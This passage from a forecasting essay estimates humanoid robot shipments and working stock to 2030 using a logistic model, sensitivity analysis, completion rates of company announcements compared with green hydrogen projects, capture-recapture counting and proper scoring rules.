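The corrected totals raise the geometric mean from 15,650 to 16,600. A sensible summary is "about 16,600, and probably between 12,000 and 25,000". The lower limit comes from company figures and the upper one from judgement.

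### Projecting to 2030

Counterpoint counted a little over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 3.4 times Counterpoint's own figure for 2025. Multiplying the raw and corrected estimates for 2025 by 3.4 gives 53,000 and 56,000 for 2026, so 55,000 is a reasonable starting point. GDN Online (2026) reported that Smart Analytics Global (SAG) expects around 60,000.

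The projection treats yearly shipments as following a logistic curve:

shipments in 2030 = K ÷ (1 + (K/S − 1)/G⁴)

S is shipments in 2026, G is the yearly growth factor while the market is far from full, and K is the level at which yearly shipments stop growing. Every input below is an assumption.

| Assumed input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments in 2026 (S) | 40,000 | 55,000 | 75,000 |
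| Early growth per year (G) | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Ceiling on yearly shipments (K) | 600,000 | 6 million | 60 million |
| Service life | 2 years | 5 years | 8 years |

The range for 2026 is wider than it would be if the errors were independent and narrower than if their correlation were 0.8. The low growth factor is slightly below the slowest growth typical of earlier products. The high one is slightly below 2.8, the result of doubling Counterpoint's or IDC's count for the first half of 2026 and dividing by the same firm's total for 2025. Growth between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 was faster, at nearly fourfold by Counterpoint's count and more than fivefold by IDC's, but such rates are unlikely to last until 2030. At the lowest ceiling, factories, shops and families together would never buy more humanoids in a year than the number of industrial robots that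 factories installed in 2025. The central service life is the one Goldman Sachs's analysts used.

Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, built a similar model for another young industry, plants that make hydrogen from renewable electricity. They drew 10,000 random combinations of starting capacity and growth rate and let the ceiling rise over time. A forecaster can build a smaller version in a spreadsheet by giving each low and high value a weight of 30% and each central value 40%, calculating the result for every combination, and sorting the results. Shipments have 27 combinations.

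Working stock here means robots still within their service life, whether or not anyone uses them. It is the sum of the shipments made within one service life. The stock calculation holds 2026 shipments at 55,000 to keep the number of combinations at 27.

| | Shipments in 2030 | Working stock at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 490,000 | 1.1 million |
| 80% range from the model | 170,000–1.8 million | 530,000–3.2 million |
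| 80% range after widening | 140,000–2.1 million | 400,000–3.9 million |
| Share of variation due to growth | 72% | 75% |
| Due to the ceiling | 16% | 13% |
| Due to shipments in 2026 | 5% | held fixed |
| Due to service life | none | 6% |
| Due to inputs acting together | 7% | 6% |

The shares are fractions of the variance of the logarithms. Growth accounts for almost three quarters of it, while the 2026 count, which the trackers and makers dispute, accounts for a twentieth. The ceiling matters mainly if growth is fast. With 2.6-fold growth and 55,000 shipments in 2026, raising the ceiling from its lowest value to its highest increases 2030 shipments from about 490,000 to 2.4 million. With 1.4-fold growth, the same change increases shipments only from 170,000 to 210,000.

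Service life has little effect because most of the robots in the 2030 stock would be less than three years old.

The last step allows for causes that the model leaves out, such as a long slump, a new safety rule or a sudden advance in what robots can do. Specialists who forecast American robot numbers for 1990 were typically wrong by a factor of two to four, mostly over eight to ten years. The growth range already covers part of this kind of error, so the widened ranges assume a further error of up to twofold in either direction, again with 80% confidence. On the logarithmic scale, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of this error and the model's own. The range grows by less than might be expected because it was already so wide.

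SAG's forecast of 500,000 humanoids in 2030 is close to the median. IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 is higher, but combinations with about 30% of the total weight give even higher figures.

### What an announcement is worth

Companies also announce how many robots they will build or ship, and these plans are tempting evidence because they concern the future. A forecaster can multiply each planned number by a completion rate, the share of similar plans that companies have carried out on time. No one has compiled completion rates for robots, but good data exist for green hydrogen.

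In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects that companies had planned to open in 2023. Only 0.3 gigawatts of new capacity opened that year.

| Announced by | Capacity planned for 2023 | Capacity that opened, as a share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.3 GW | 7% |
| 2022 | 2.6 GW | 12% |
| 2023 | 1.0 GW | 30% |

The much-quoted 7% overstates how well the early plans did, because most of the 0.3 gigawatts came from projects announced later. Virtually none of the projects announced by 2021 opened on time. Developers delayed 86% of the capacity planned by 2021, and the other 14% disappeared from the database. No project still without a final investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on time, and most of those with funding or under construction were also late.

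Newer data show no improvement. According to IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, a page by Ueckerdt's group at an Austrian university, companies delivered 0.5 gigawatts on time out of the 12.5 announced a year earlier, or 4%. Yet total capacity grew by more than 50% a year over five years, so a low completion rate is a reason to distrust the plans but not evidence of slow growth.

Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest that hydrogen developers may announce projects to attract attention or subsidies, and robot makers have some of the same motives. But the analogy fails in an important way, because a hydrogen plant is a large, partly custom-built project that depends on one site, its customers and usually a subsidy. A humanoid is a factory product, so a maker that loses one buyer can sell the same robot to another. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that solar panels and wind turbines, which are also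 highly modular, have not had failure rates as high as those of hydrogen projects.

Fitting robots into a workplace is closer to the hydrogen case. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running at a factory, but only one to two weeks for each copy of that workstation. Completion rates for hydrogen projects are therefore probably a better guide to promises about a first site than to promises about later ones.

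In the same July 2026 article, AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots that year. Two earlier plans provide rough completion rates. Tesla built between 3% and 16% of the 5,000 humanoids it hoped to make in 2025, depending on the tracker, and SoftBank made about 45% of the Pepper robots its sales plan implied. These rates should apply only to robots a company hasn't yet delivered. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot had shipped 9,700 by the end of June, so it needed about 35,300 more to reach the middle of its target range. If it shipped 3% to 45% of those, its total for the year would be between 10,800 and 25,600.

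Later data fit that range. HumanoidMegaHub attributes 28.8% of Counterpoint's third-quarter shipment total to AgiBot, or about 4,600 robots. If AgiBot ships as many in the fourth quarter, its total for the year will be about 18,900, less than half its target. The comparison isn't exact, because the target may include robots that Counterpoint doesn't class as humanoids.

Counterpoint Research reported in August that UBTECH had raised its 2026 shipment guidance for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, although the company had sold only 921 full-size humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. Raised guidance is weak evidence of higher sales until shipments start to catch up with it.

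Forecasters should also adjust customers' plans downward. IDC found that more than 80% of users intend to use robots for tasks such as stacking pallets and tending machines within three years. Vartanova and colleagues, reviewing earlier consumer research, note that surveys of buying intentions overestimate how many people later buy. Companies may be more careful than shoppers, but planning to try a robot is still a much weaker commitment than ordering one.

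### Estimating what nobody has listed

Forecasters can compare incomplete lists of the places that use humanoids to roughly estimate how many places are missing from all of them. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one researcher finds 80 workplaces with humanoids in news reports, and another finds 60 in job advertisements. If 24 workplaces are on both lists, the second researcher found 24 of the first one's 80, or 30%. If job advertisements reveal the same 30% of all workplaces, then the 60 on the second list are 30% of the total, which must be 200. In general:

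total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both

The two researchers have seen 116 different workplaces, so about 84 of the estimated 200 are on neither list. Chance alone makes that total uncertain by about 50 in either direction.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a workplace more likely to be on the other. This is probably false for robot deployments. A famous car factory appears in the news and also advertises many jobs, while a small warehouse may do neither. Suppose there are 300 workplaces, 100 prominent and 200 obscure, and each list includes 60% of the prominent ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 80 workplaces, with 38 on both, and the formula gives about 168 instead of 300.

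Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one list covers China and the other the United States, they will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. The same happens if factories appear under their owners' names on one list and their towns' names on the other. A third list helps because a forecaster can compare the estimates from different pairs of lists. Applying the formula separately to large and small workplaces also helps.

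Lists from a safety inspector and a parts supplier would be a better choice than the customer lists of two trackers, which may both come from the same makers' press releases. The result is still a number of workplaces, so a forecaster has to multiply it by an estimate of robots per workplace to get a number of robots.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A forecast needs an exact date. In January 2026, Counterpoint Research forecast that cumulative humanoid installations would exceed 100,000 "by 2027". If makers keep shipping 16,000 a quarter, Counterpoint's running total since the start of 2025 will be about 70,000 at the beginning of 2027 and 135,000 at the end, so the forecast would be right only if "by 2027" means by the end of that year.

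The forecast also needs a named source to settle it. It could read, "Counterpoint's first published count of humanoid shipments in 2027 will exceed 100,000. If Counterpoint publishes none by 30 June 2028, IDC's count will be used instead." Specifying the first published count prevents a later revision from changing the result.

A second forecast in Counterpoint's release may be more informative. Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and car-making to account for 72% of installations in 2027, but manufacturing and warehousing accounted for 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Total sales may therefore reach the forecast level while the robots go to different customers than Counterpoint expected.

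A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by giving their honest probability. The simplest example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If they really believe 70%, their expected score is 0.21. Saying 90% to sound confident would raise that to 0.25, and so would saying 50%.

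Ranges need a different scoring rule. For an 80% range, the interval score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives 60,000–180,000 shipments for 2027 and another gives 90,000–130,000. If the outcome is 100,000, the wide range scores 120,000 and the narrow one 40,000. If the outcome is 200,000, the wide range scores 320,000 and the narrow one 740,000.

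New evidence should change the forecast between scoring dates, but some evidence deserves more weight. If shipments in the fourth quarter of 2026 are 24,000 instead of 16,000, the starting count rises by 15% and the forecast for 2030 rises by at most about as much. Evidence that raises the expected yearly growth factor from 1.9 to 2.1 raises the 2030 forecast by up to 49%. A forecaster should therefore spend more time on signs of lasting demand than on the latest total.

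Repeat orders are probably the best of these signs. Suppose a forecaster thinks demand is equally likely to last or to be a passing fashion, and expects 60% of customers to reorder within a year if it will last but only 20% if it won't. If five out of ten customers reorder in that time, that result is 7.6 times as likely if demand will last, which raises the probability of lasting demand from 50% to 88%. This calculation assumes that the customers decide independently. If all ten belong to one government programme, they are closer to a single observation.

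Hours of useful work per robot come next, along with how often people have to step in. If shipments double while hours per robot halve, total work stays the same, and buyers will eventually notice. Installation time matters because it limits how fast a satisfied customer can add robots, and AgiBot's reported drop from four months to two weeks would be important if other companies matched it. A new funding round or production target should change the forecast very little.

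### The danger of false precision

This arithmetic can make guesses look like measurements, as happened with a 2022 hydrogen forecast. Odenweller and colleagues assumed that companies would finish every project under construction on time, along with 30% of those at the feasibility stage. Their probability range for world capacity in 2023 had an average of 3.49 gigawatts and a minimum of 1.02. Odenweller and Ueckerdt later put the actual figure at about 0.92. It fell below the entire range, only a year or so after the forecast, because the range's lower limit depended on an assumption about construction schedules.

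Drawing 10,000 random combinations could not have prevented that mistake, because every draw used the same assumption. The humanoid projection has the same weakness. If yearly growth is 1.1-fold or fourfold, shipments in 2030 will probably fall outside even the widened range.

For most purposes, a simple calculation gives the same forecast as the full procedure, and a reader can check it with a calculator. If shipments start at 55,000 and grow 1.4-fold to 2.6-fold a year for four years, they will reach between 210,000 and 2.5 million in 2030. The full procedure, which includes ceilings, weights and widening, gives a range of 140,000 to 2.1 million.

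The longer calculation is still useful for showing which assumptions matter. A good estimate of growth would narrow a forecast for 2030 a lot, while further argument over the 2025 count would barely narrow it. The forecast itself needs only one or two significant figures. Roughly half a million humanoids will ship in 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of fewer than about 140,000 and a one-in-ten chance of more than about two million.
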